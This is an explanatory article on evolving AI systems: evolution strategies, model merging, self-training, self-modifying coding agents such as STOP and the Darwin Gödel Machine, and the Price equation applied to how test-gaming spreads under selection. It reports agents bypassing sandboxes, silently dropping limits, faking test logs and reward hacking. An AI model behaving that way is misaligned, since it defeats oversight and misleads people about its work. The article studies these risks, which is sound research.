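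Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with evolution, using up to 1,048,576 copies per step. It predicted text slightly better than a model of similar dimensions trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step, but training it took about 180 times as much processor time. Because it needs so much more computation, evolution makes sense mainly when data is scarce or when the model has parts that gradients can't pass through.

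In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) found that for a grid 4,096 wide, the simpler noise makes the update only 0.098% noisier than full noise would. They also constructed a case in which the simpler noise pushes the weights away from the best solution, although this can't happen when the score is a simple quadratic function of the weights. Their improved version scores each noise pattern once instead of twice, using the other copies' average score as the baseline. In 14 tests with equal training time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

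### A trait that the algorithm selects

Evolution strategies maximise the average score of noisy copies of a model, which can differ from the score of the model without noise. Suppose one set of weights solves 90% of tasks but its noisy copies average 50%, while another solves 80% and its copies average 78%. An evolution strategy favours the second, and so selects for weights that tolerate noise, even though nobody included this trait in the score.

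The mathematics is short. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, start from the error of a noisy copy, which for small noise is roughly:

error at θ + σ × (slope × ε) + (σ²/2) × (curvature × ε²)

The slope is how fast the error changes as a weight moves, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. When we average over many copies, the slope term disappears because the noise is positive as often as it is negative. The curvature term remains because ε² averages 1. With many weights, the average error of the copies is therefore the model's own error plus σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures. Minimising this average penalises sharp valleys, where a small change to the weights raises the error a lot. In experiments, the estimated curvature fell during fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a small language model, with a closely related method.

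*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed an extreme form of the effect. On a doughnut-shaped landscape, with high scores on the ring and zero in the hole, an evolution strategy with enough noise settled in the hole, where the central model scored zero but its noisy copies landed on the ring.

They then compared controllers that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk about equally well. After random changes to the weights, controllers from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from a gradient-based method or a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm also used random noise but scored each individual separately, which suggests that the robustness comes from averaging and that noise alone is not enough to produce it.

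The effect may be weaker in very large models. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that as the number of weights grows, the method becomes equivalent to an ordinary estimate of the gradient. Sarkar and colleagues prove a similar result for noise that shrinks fast enough as the model grows. Both results describe a limit, so we can't use them to predict how much robustness a particular training run will produce.

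Lehman and colleagues suggest that robust weights might be easier to compress, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that they might be harder to corrupt in later training. Both ideas are still conjectures. The robustness also covers only what the score measures. If noise made half the copies dishonest but left their maths intact, their average maths score would stay the same.

### Drift and forgetting

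An evolution strategy makes many changes to the weights that don't affect the score. Abdi and colleagues used one to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, and also tested the model on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. It did not decline this way in a model trained with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

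Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain this movement as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, the scores neither push the weights anywhere nor pull them back, so the noise from each step accumulates. The expected distance from the starting point is:

distance² = α² × T × d / N

Here T is the number of steps and d is the number of weights. In their experiment α was 0.00075, d was about 4 billion and N was 30. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, compared with 1.00 and 1.84 for GRPO at the same stages. So nearly all of the movement was drift, meaning change that selection did not cause. Doubling the population N would halve the squared distance.

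After the evolved model had learned four tasks in a row, its score on a broad test of knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the score of the model trained with GRPO had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following precise instructions, however, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

Ba and colleagues argue that large drift need not cause forgetting. Their evolved models drifted 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO models, but for three models trained on school maths, the average chance of solving a problem from another subject within 32 attempts rose. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so overfitting could explain their result too.

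Much of the drift also appears removable. When Ba and colleagues reset the smallest changes, which made up 78% to 93% of all changed weights, the models largely kept the skill they had been trained in.

All of these tests measure skills. Honesty and caution could drift in the same way whenever the score ignores them.

### Reward hacking under evolution and reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies may be less prone to reward hacking, meaning raising the score without doing the task. The evidence is an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers. They rewarded it only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, whether or not its answer was right.

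When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced a few nonsense symbols of about the right length. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour could prevent this. The evolved models had no such penalty and earned similar rewards, but none of them produced nonsense in four runs at each of two settings.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning explores by choosing each piece of text at random, which gives it many chances to find a single symbol that earns a high reward. The second is that an evolution strategy also requires copies of the model with slightly different weights to score well, and a fragile trick may not work in those copies.

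The second explanation is limited because a habit such as writing code that recognises the test cases might also survive small changes to the weights. Averaging over copies would then favour it like any other robust way to score well.

We know more about cheating after reinforcement learning than after evolution strategies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on example answers exploited the tests in 0.4% to 0.8% of cases, and the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning did so in 12% to 16%. Their training also differed in other ways. The comparison did not include an evolved model, so the case for evolution strategies still depends on one crude trick, one model and one task.

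### Breeding models by merging

Merging creates a new model by combining the weights of existing ones, without further training. This can work when the parents descend from the same original model, because each weight then has a similar role in all of them. For example, Hoy and colleagues merged their evolved model with their GRPO model, and the merged models performed about as well as both parents, and often better than either.

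The difficulty in merging models is choosing the proportions. Takuya Akiba and colleagues used evolution for this in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), where each variant is a recipe for combining the parent models. They evolved two kinds of recipe. One sets the mixing proportions for each layer, so that a layer might be 70% one parent and 30% another. The other keeps the layers intact and evolves the order in which text passes through layers taken from different parents. The two can be combined.

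To find good proportions, researchers often use an algorithm called CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) sets out the steps for merging:

1. Draw a set of recipes at random from a cloud centred on the current best guess.
2. Build and score the merged model for each recipe, and rank them.
3. Move the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the best recipes.
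4. Adjust the size and shape of the cloud, using the direction in which the centre has been moving.

The last step is the main difference from the evolution strategies above, whose noise is the same size in every direction. Suppose the best recipes keep taking more of the maths model in the early layers and less in the late ones. The cloud then stretches in that direction, so the next recipes spread further along it. CMA-ES does this by keeping a table of how every pair of numbers varies together. The table is small for a recipe of a few dozen proportions, but for 4 billion weights it would have 16 billion billion entries.

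Akiba and colleagues merged a Japanese language model with one specialised in maths. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the merged model achieved top performance on maths problems in Japanese, which neither original model could do well. It also reports that a typical search for a good combination may need to score hundreds of merged models. Bayesian optimisation, which predicts which combination to try next, gets competitive results with far fewer.

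### What a merged model inherits

A merged model can inherit unsafe behaviour along with useful skills. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites Hammoud and colleagues (2024), who found that one misaligned parent can compromise the safety of a merge even when the other parents are aligned. If the search scores candidates only on maths, it can still select a merge that draws heavily on such a parent.

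The same paper shows that parents don't pass on their traits equally. Its experiment merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to judge whether a prompt was harmful and the other to refuse harmful prompts. With each of four merging methods, the merged model kept the refusals but largely lost the ability to judge harm. Refusal training had changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much as judgment training had, so it overwhelmed the other parent's contribution. A trait's survival in a merge can therefore depend on how much training changed the weights rather than on how useful the trait is.

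Blending a model that has learned to follow instructions with the base model it started from gives a more gradual result. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with two models, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share increased, scores on a test of avoiding toxic language fell towards the base model's level, while hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that such blends add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. This argument doesn't cover merges between two specialised models, since one of them may be worse than the base model they share.

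### Training a model on its own successes

In self-training, a model's own answers become its training data. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early and influential version, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions with known answers, and the loop keeps the reasoning that leads to the right answer. If the model gets a question wrong, the loop gives it the correct answer and prompts it to write reasoning that reaches it. The loop then trains the original model on all the reasoning it kept and repeats the process with the newly trained model.

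STaR needs people to supply the questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes this requirement by having the model set its own tasks. Each task is based on a short program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, so that the list 1, 2, 4 gives 6. The model can turn this into three kinds of task:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
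- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

The loop starts with a small set of seed tasks. For the first two kinds of task, the loop gives the model some earlier examples, and the model proposes a new program and input. The loop runs the program and accepts the proposal only if the code works, contains nothing unsafe and gives the same output every time. For the third kind, the loop takes an existing program, and the model writes new inputs and a description.

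The same model then tries to solve the tasks, and the loop checks its answers by running code. Correct solutions earn a reward. Proposed tasks also earn a reward, with more for harder ones, but tasks that the model always or never solves earn nothing because they would teach it little. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded proposals and solutions more likely. On average, the resulting models did better on coding and maths tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples.

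### Why this counts as evolution

Self-training meets the conditions for selection. The variants are the model's answers, and a check determines which of them contribute to the next model. Traits are inherited through retraining, because a model trained on certain answers becomes more likely to write similar ones. In STaR, each round of training starts again from the original weights, so one round influences the next only through the text.

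In a simplified example, a model writes 100 answers, and 60 of them admit some doubt. The model tends to express doubt on harder questions, so 30% of the answers that admit doubt are correct, compared with 40% of the confident ones. The filter keeps the correct answers, 18 that admit doubt and 16 that don't, so the share that admits doubt falls from 60% to 53%. If the retrained model copies these proportions and the success rates stay the same, another round reduces the share to 46%.

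Admitting doubt became less common because it appeared more often in answers to hard questions, and those answers fail the check more often. The check measured only correctness, and admitting doubt did not cause any of the errors.

Filtering only trains a model to copy its good answers, while the reinforcement learning in Absolute Zero also makes poorly rewarded answers less likely, but both favor answers that score well.

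### Cost, diversity and inspection

| | Evolution strategies | Evolutionary merging | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main cost** | Scoring many copies at every step | Scoring up to hundreds of merged models | Writing and checking answers, then training by gradients |
| **Source of variation** | Random noise around one model | Traits that the parents already have | The tasks and answers the model can produce |
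| **What people can read** | Scores only | The recipe | The tasks and answers |

Merging usually takes the least compute because it involves no training, but the parent models must already be trained. Evolution strategies need little memory because they only run the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a related method that fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, where gradient training would have needed eight.

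Evolution strategies seem to preserve more varied solutions than reinforcement learning does. Ba and colleagues measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in 32 attempts. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average over six tasks started at 78.6%, fell to 77.0% after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rose to 80.4% after evolution strategies. GRPO did better on a single attempt, with 47.1% against 45.9%. *Beyond the Best Guess* reports the same advantage for evolution strategies over many attempts in models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Self-training with reinforcement learning may similarly narrow the range of a model's solutions, because it reinforces those the model already finds.

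Some of these methods are much easier to inspect than others. An evolution strategy makes billions of small changes to the weights, most of them random. A merging recipe is short enough to read and shows which parent supplied each layer, but not which of that parent's traits the merged model inherited.

Researchers can detect some of the selection in self-training by reading the text the model is trained on. In the example above, they could discover that the loop was selecting against doubt by counting the answers that express doubt before and after the filter. But training data can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it, and self-training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data looks harmless.

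## How do agents that rewrite their own code work?

The scaffold around an agent's language model is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can also edit its own scaffold. Researchers give the agent its source files, ask for an improvement, and test the new version. Versions that still work make the next changes. The language model stays the same throughout, and people can read every change to the scaffold.

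### STOP, an early case

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program they call an improver. It receives a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on itself, as long as there is a way to score improvers. STOP scores them by the solutions they produce:

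score of an improver = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here n is the number of practice tasks, and uₖ is the score of the solution to task k after the improver has worked on it. In each round, the current improver produces several candidate successors and scores them with this formula, and the best one becomes the next improver.

In the main practice task, a program had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples. Each label showed whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contained an odd number of ones, but some of the example labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement.

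The team then tested an improver from the fourth round on five other tasks. It beat the seed improver on all of them, though by very different margins. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, it scored 75.1% to the seed improver's 21.2%, but on an assignment problem it scored only 22.1% to the seed's 20.6%. During self-improvement, the model's prompts had contained the improver's code but not the puzzle, which may be why the changes were general enough to transfer.

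Weaker models made their improvers worse on average. This happened with both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as replacing random strings in the code, did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver.

STOP also produced an early example of selection against a trait. At first, Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on the number of model calls into the improver's instructions without strictly enforcing them. Most early programs followed the limits, but those that didn't scored better, so the loop favoured them. Other limits were lost through careless copying, when the model left them out of rewritten code and described the change as simplification.

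The team also measured how often such changes appear before any selection. They asked GPT-4 for 10,000 separate improvements of the seed improver, which ran generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do. About 0.42% of GPT-4's versions bypassed the sandbox, compared with 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A written warning did not reduce either rate. The comments in the code usually gave efficiency as the reason for bypassing the sandbox.

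STOP has a single line of descent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent. The agent has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 iterations, each of which goes through six steps:

1. **Draw a parent.** The loop picks an agent from the archive at random, with chances that depend on its score and its number of children.
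2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and the log of a task it failed. It chooses one general improvement and describes it in the form of a feature request.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives this request as a programming task, with a copy of its own code as the project to work on. The edited copy is the child.
4. **Check that the child runs.** The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it has lost the ability to edit code, the loop discards it.
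5. **Score the child.** A working child attempts 50 more tasks. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
6. **Store the child.** Every working child enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The loop discards many children at the fourth step. In the main run, only 51.3% of them could still edit code.

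The diagnosing model also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees. The model could therefore pass answers to the agent through its feature requests. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

### Choosing a parent

The parent-selection rule favours agents that score well but have few working children. It has three parts:

- score term = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))
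- weight = score term / (1 + number of working children)
- chance = the agent's weight / the sum of all the weights

The score term is close to 0 for poor agents and close to 1 for excellent ones, and it changes fastest around a score of 50%. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score term | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
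| Y | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| Z | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

Agent Y is the most likely parent even though X has a higher score. If X had no children either, its chance of being chosen would be 63%. Agent Z is a weak candidate, but its chance never reaches zero.

The cautious prompt C from the toy loop, which fixed 30% of the bugs while prompt A fixed 60%, would have fared better under this rule. If they were agents in this archive, C would begin with about a sixth of A's chance of being chosen as a parent. Once A had six working children, C would be more likely to be chosen if it still had none. The archive would preserve C's caution, but the rule would not require C's descendants to be cautious.

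### What the runs found

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries to resolve real problem reports from Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These scores date from May 2025, and the agents made all their edits with a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, 50.0% nearly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, which scored 51.0% on the same tasks. Coding agents are now far more capable and often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing versions within the experiment.

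These results may also be somewhat inflated. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop used to compare agents, the winner scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so part of the winner's lead on the smaller set was probably luck or a good fit to those tasks. The SWE-bench result could have the same problem, because it comes from 200 tasks that the loop also used in choosing parent agents.

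The agents gained most from practical changes to their tools and routines. Two changes let them view part of a file and replace a single passage without rewriting the whole file. Another detected when a proposed fix was empty or changed only the test files, and made the agent try again. Later versions wrote several fixes and used another model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed:

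| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, scores rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. So about 60% of the improvement did not require agents to become better at editing. The rest of the gain suggests that they did become better at it. So does the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

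The compared runs had the same number of iterations but different costs. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result at least appears stable.

### Strong descendants of weak ancestors

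Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because a single bad edit then held back every later agent. With the archive, the loop could continue from a weak agent or go back to an earlier one. Two of the winner's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

The same idea can also fail in one agent and succeed in another. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes two agents from the SWE-bench run that both tried to add finer-grained editing. One scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. A loop that discarded an idea after one poor implementation could have missed the better one.

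The version that always edits the best agent copies the approach of SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). SICA also keeps an archive, but its current best agent always makes the next change. SICA scores agents on running time and cost as well as benchmark results.

### Transfer to other models and tests

The evolved agents were sometimes much better with a different model inside, and sometimes hardly better at all:

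| Agent evolved on | Model used in the transfer test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains are only a little over one point. The loop had tested its Polyglot agents with o3-mini, and many of the changes may therefore have fixed weaknesses that the Claude models did not share.

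Improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This is good evidence that the SWE-bench agent had not just adapted to its own test. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

### Does a good score make a good parent?

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that better coders are better self-improvers. For each agent in completed searches, they compared the score the search had used to select it with the best score among its descendants.

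An agent's own score was only weakly related to how well its descendants did. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.41 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.36 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For SICA, the figures were 0.44 and 0.27. An agent with a high score can have descendants that never improve, and a mediocre agent can have very successful ones.

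The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It pools the test results of the whole group. In this example, each agent has attempted 20 tasks:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 30 of 60, or 50% |
| Agent Q | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 36 of 60, or 60% |

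The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor P, which has a higher score than Q and the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor Q because Q's children have done better.

A new agent has no descendants to judge it by, so the system chooses parents by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results of that agent and its descendants make plausible. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The range is wide when there are few results, which gives new agents a chance of being chosen.

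Wang and colleagues found that the clade measure predicted the quality of an agent's descendants better than the agent's own score did. They left out the most closely related test results so that the measure could not include the outcome it was predicting. The correlation was 0.87 on Polyglot but 0.51 on the SWE-bench tasks, not far above SICA's 0.44. When they gave more weight to predictions based on more tests, the SWE-bench figure rose to 0.78, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's fell to 0.29. Part of the advantage may come from a clade having more test results than a single agent.

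They then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 task attempts each:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The order is the same on both benchmarks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. The difference in processor time is clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Much of this saving probably comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scheduling, which starts a new edit or test whenever a processor is free.

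In a larger run with 8,000 task attempts, the system raised the score of an agent using GPT-5-mini from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The improvement partly carried over to tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, where the agent scored 40.1% and its ancestor scored 34.8%.

The clade measure is still a measure of capability. It selects for lines of agents that keep getting better at coding and gives no weight to any other trait they pass on.

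### Hyperagents and an editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine can improve how an agent edits code, but not how the loop selects what to edit. People wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, which are specific to programming, and no agent can change them. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could get better at it without getting better at modifying its own code.

*Hyperagents* removes this restriction by putting the agent that does the task (the solver) and the agent that changes the code (the improver) in one editable program. The improver can therefore rewrite itself as well as the solver. At first, the solver just makes a single call to a language model. The improver starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, though it can also see earlier test results and how many iterations remain.

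The experiments covered four kinds of work:

- **Coding:** solving Polyglot exercises.
- **Paper review:** predicting whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper.
- **Robot training:** writing the reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised on walking forward, and the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible.
- **Maths grading:** marking solutions to Olympiad problems. The team kept this domain back to test whether an improver could help with unfamiliar work.

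In coding, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% over five runs. This is comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, even though nobody had designed the improver for coding. A single set of runs covered paper review and robot training together:

| System | Papers predicted correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
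| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Existing human-made solution | 63% | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. Guessing would be right about half the time, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. The three other zeros are medians, so most of those runs probably never fixed the format. Much of the rise to 71% came from learning to format answers correctly. The existing reviewing agent, at 63%, is a fairer baseline.

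Robot training provides better evidence. Hyperagents usually found rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often found rewards that only taught it to stand tall. Still, the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant in either domain.

When the improvers could modify themselves, they built tools that human researchers would recognise, such as records of scores across generations and notes on what had worked. In one set of notes, an improver described an early reviewer as accurate but too harsh, and a later one as far too lenient. Another improver noticed that its agent was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. Some improvers also planned their remaining iterations and scheduled ambitious changes early in a run and cautious ones near the end.

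Many of the edits still fail. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) ran Hyperagents on coding tasks and measured what share of new agents solved at least four of ten preliminary problems, the threshold for the full test. In the median run, only 5% did. When the improver received feedback from a model trained to predict the effects of edits, the figure rose to 45%.

### Separating the improver from the solver

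If an agent's score rises, its solver may be better, its improver may be better, or both. *Hyperagents* used a transfer test to find out which. The team took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them maths grading, a task new to them. Each improver had 50 attempts to produce a better solver and could not change itself during the test. The team selected the best solver on one set of problems and measured its gain on another.

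They then transferred the two parts separately:

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Solver only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Improver only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improver. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test, although they had done well on the paper and robotics tasks. That success seems to have depended on instructions people had written for those domains.

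The gain is again measured from zero because the starting grader also answered in the wrong format. The original improver usually failed to correct this in 50 attempts, so the test shows that evolved improvers were much better at getting a new task to work. It is weaker evidence of how much they could raise the score after that. Earlier experience clearly gave hyperagents a faster start, but perhaps not a higher final score. After 200 more iterations of self-modification, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those starting fresh reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

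An experienced improver could also build on good human work, raising an existing grading program's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this test as a useful precedent for measuring improvers separately. It recommends comparing old and new improvers from the same starting information, and reporting gains relative to the number of tests, tokens and computing time used. *Hyperagents* counted iterations instead, and an evolved improver may make more model calls in each one, so its advantage could be smaller if both improvers used the same resources.

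*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls this kind of experiment a same-start comparison and counts STOP, which had mixed results, as an earlier example. A comparison for another system, AIDE², was inconclusive.

### What the agents could not change

| Part | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Code that makes the edits | Editable | Editable | Editable |
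| Method for deciding what to change | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | None, since there is a single line | Fixed | Fixed in the main runs |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

One side experiment let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice, and in every run they soon reinvented a standard method that gives extra weight to rarely tried options. With their rules, the average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

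*Hyperagents* lists the fixed tasks and fixed outer loop among its main limitations, and says its results do not yet demonstrate unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Another limit is that the language model itself does not change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training code to produce a new model, but none of the systems described here did so.

*Hyperagents* kept the scoring code out of the agents' reach, partly to stop them from raising their scores by rewriting it. An agent can still exploit a test it cannot edit. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent faked the logs of tests it had never run.

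## Why does selecting for one score change other traits?

A loop copies whole variants, so when one scores well, all its traits spread, including those that had no effect on the score. Traits also change through chance and imperfect copying. Biologists have an equation that separates these causes, and it applies to prompts, code and weights as well as to animals.

### The Price equation

George Price worked out the equation in London around 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

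change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

- z is how much of the trait a variant has. If a variant either has the trait or lacks it, z is 1 or 0, and the average of z is the share of variants with the trait.
- w is the number of offspring a variant leaves, or any number proportional to it.
- w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer.
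- Δz is the difference between a variant's trait and the average trait of its offspring.
- E means the average over all the parents.

The covariance part is the change due to selection, and the rest is due to imperfect inheritance, which includes edits, retraining and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using the equation to measure how much of an evolutionary algorithm's progress comes from selection and how much from mutation and recombination.

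The equation holds for any two generations, whatever happened between them, so some biologists dismiss it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, but argues that it is useful because it isolates selection from everything else. The equation covers only one generation at a time. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that repeating the calculation requires the full distribution of variants, not just the averages.

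### How gaming spreads

Suppose a loop has 100 coding agents. Ten of them game the visible tests, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases, and score 0.70. The other 90 don't game the tests and score 0.50. The loop makes exact copies of agents in proportion to their scores.

The average score is 0.52. The covariance is 0.10 × 0.70 − 0.10 × 0.52, or 0.018. Dividing by 0.52 gives 0.035, so the gaming share rises from 10% to 13.5% in one generation. Each generation multiplies the ratio of gaming to honest agents by 1.4, since 0.70 is 1.4 times 0.50. The gaming share reaches 37% after five generations and about 76% after ten.

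The average score also rises from 0.52 to 0.65. If the gaming agents are no better at coding than the honest ones, none of this increase reflects better coding, and scores on a held-out test would not rise.

Suppose an audit inspects the offspring and turns some of the gaming ones honest. This correction is a negative number in the inheritance part of the equation. To keep the gaming share at 10%, the audit must cancel the rise of 3.5 points, which means turning about 26% of the gaming offspring honest in every generation. If it catches only 20%, the share rises until it settles at 30%, where selection and correction balance. To eliminate gaming, the audit has to catch at least 29%. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a similar balance in living things, where selection often improves a trait while imperfect inheritance degrades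 it.

Stricter selection makes the audit's job much harder:

| Selection rule | Gaming share among offspring | Share of gaming offspring the audit must correct to hold gaming at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in proportion to score | 13.5% | 26% |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, for agents without children | 16.4% | 39% |
| Keep the top half | 20% | 50% |
| Keep the top tenth | 100% | 90% |

When the loop keeps only the top tenth, the ten gaming agents take every place, and no honest agents remain after one generation. Even a tiny advantage would be enough. If gaming raised the score only from 0.50 to 0.51, keeping the top tenth would still increase the share of gaming agents from 10% to 100%, while copying agents in proportion to their scores would increase it to 10.2%.

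A successor designed by an agent may differ from that agent far more than these copies differ from their originals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case as a branching tree of programs, where people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Average fitness need not rise in this model, because a successful program may design poor successors. But average fitness converges on the best reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself.

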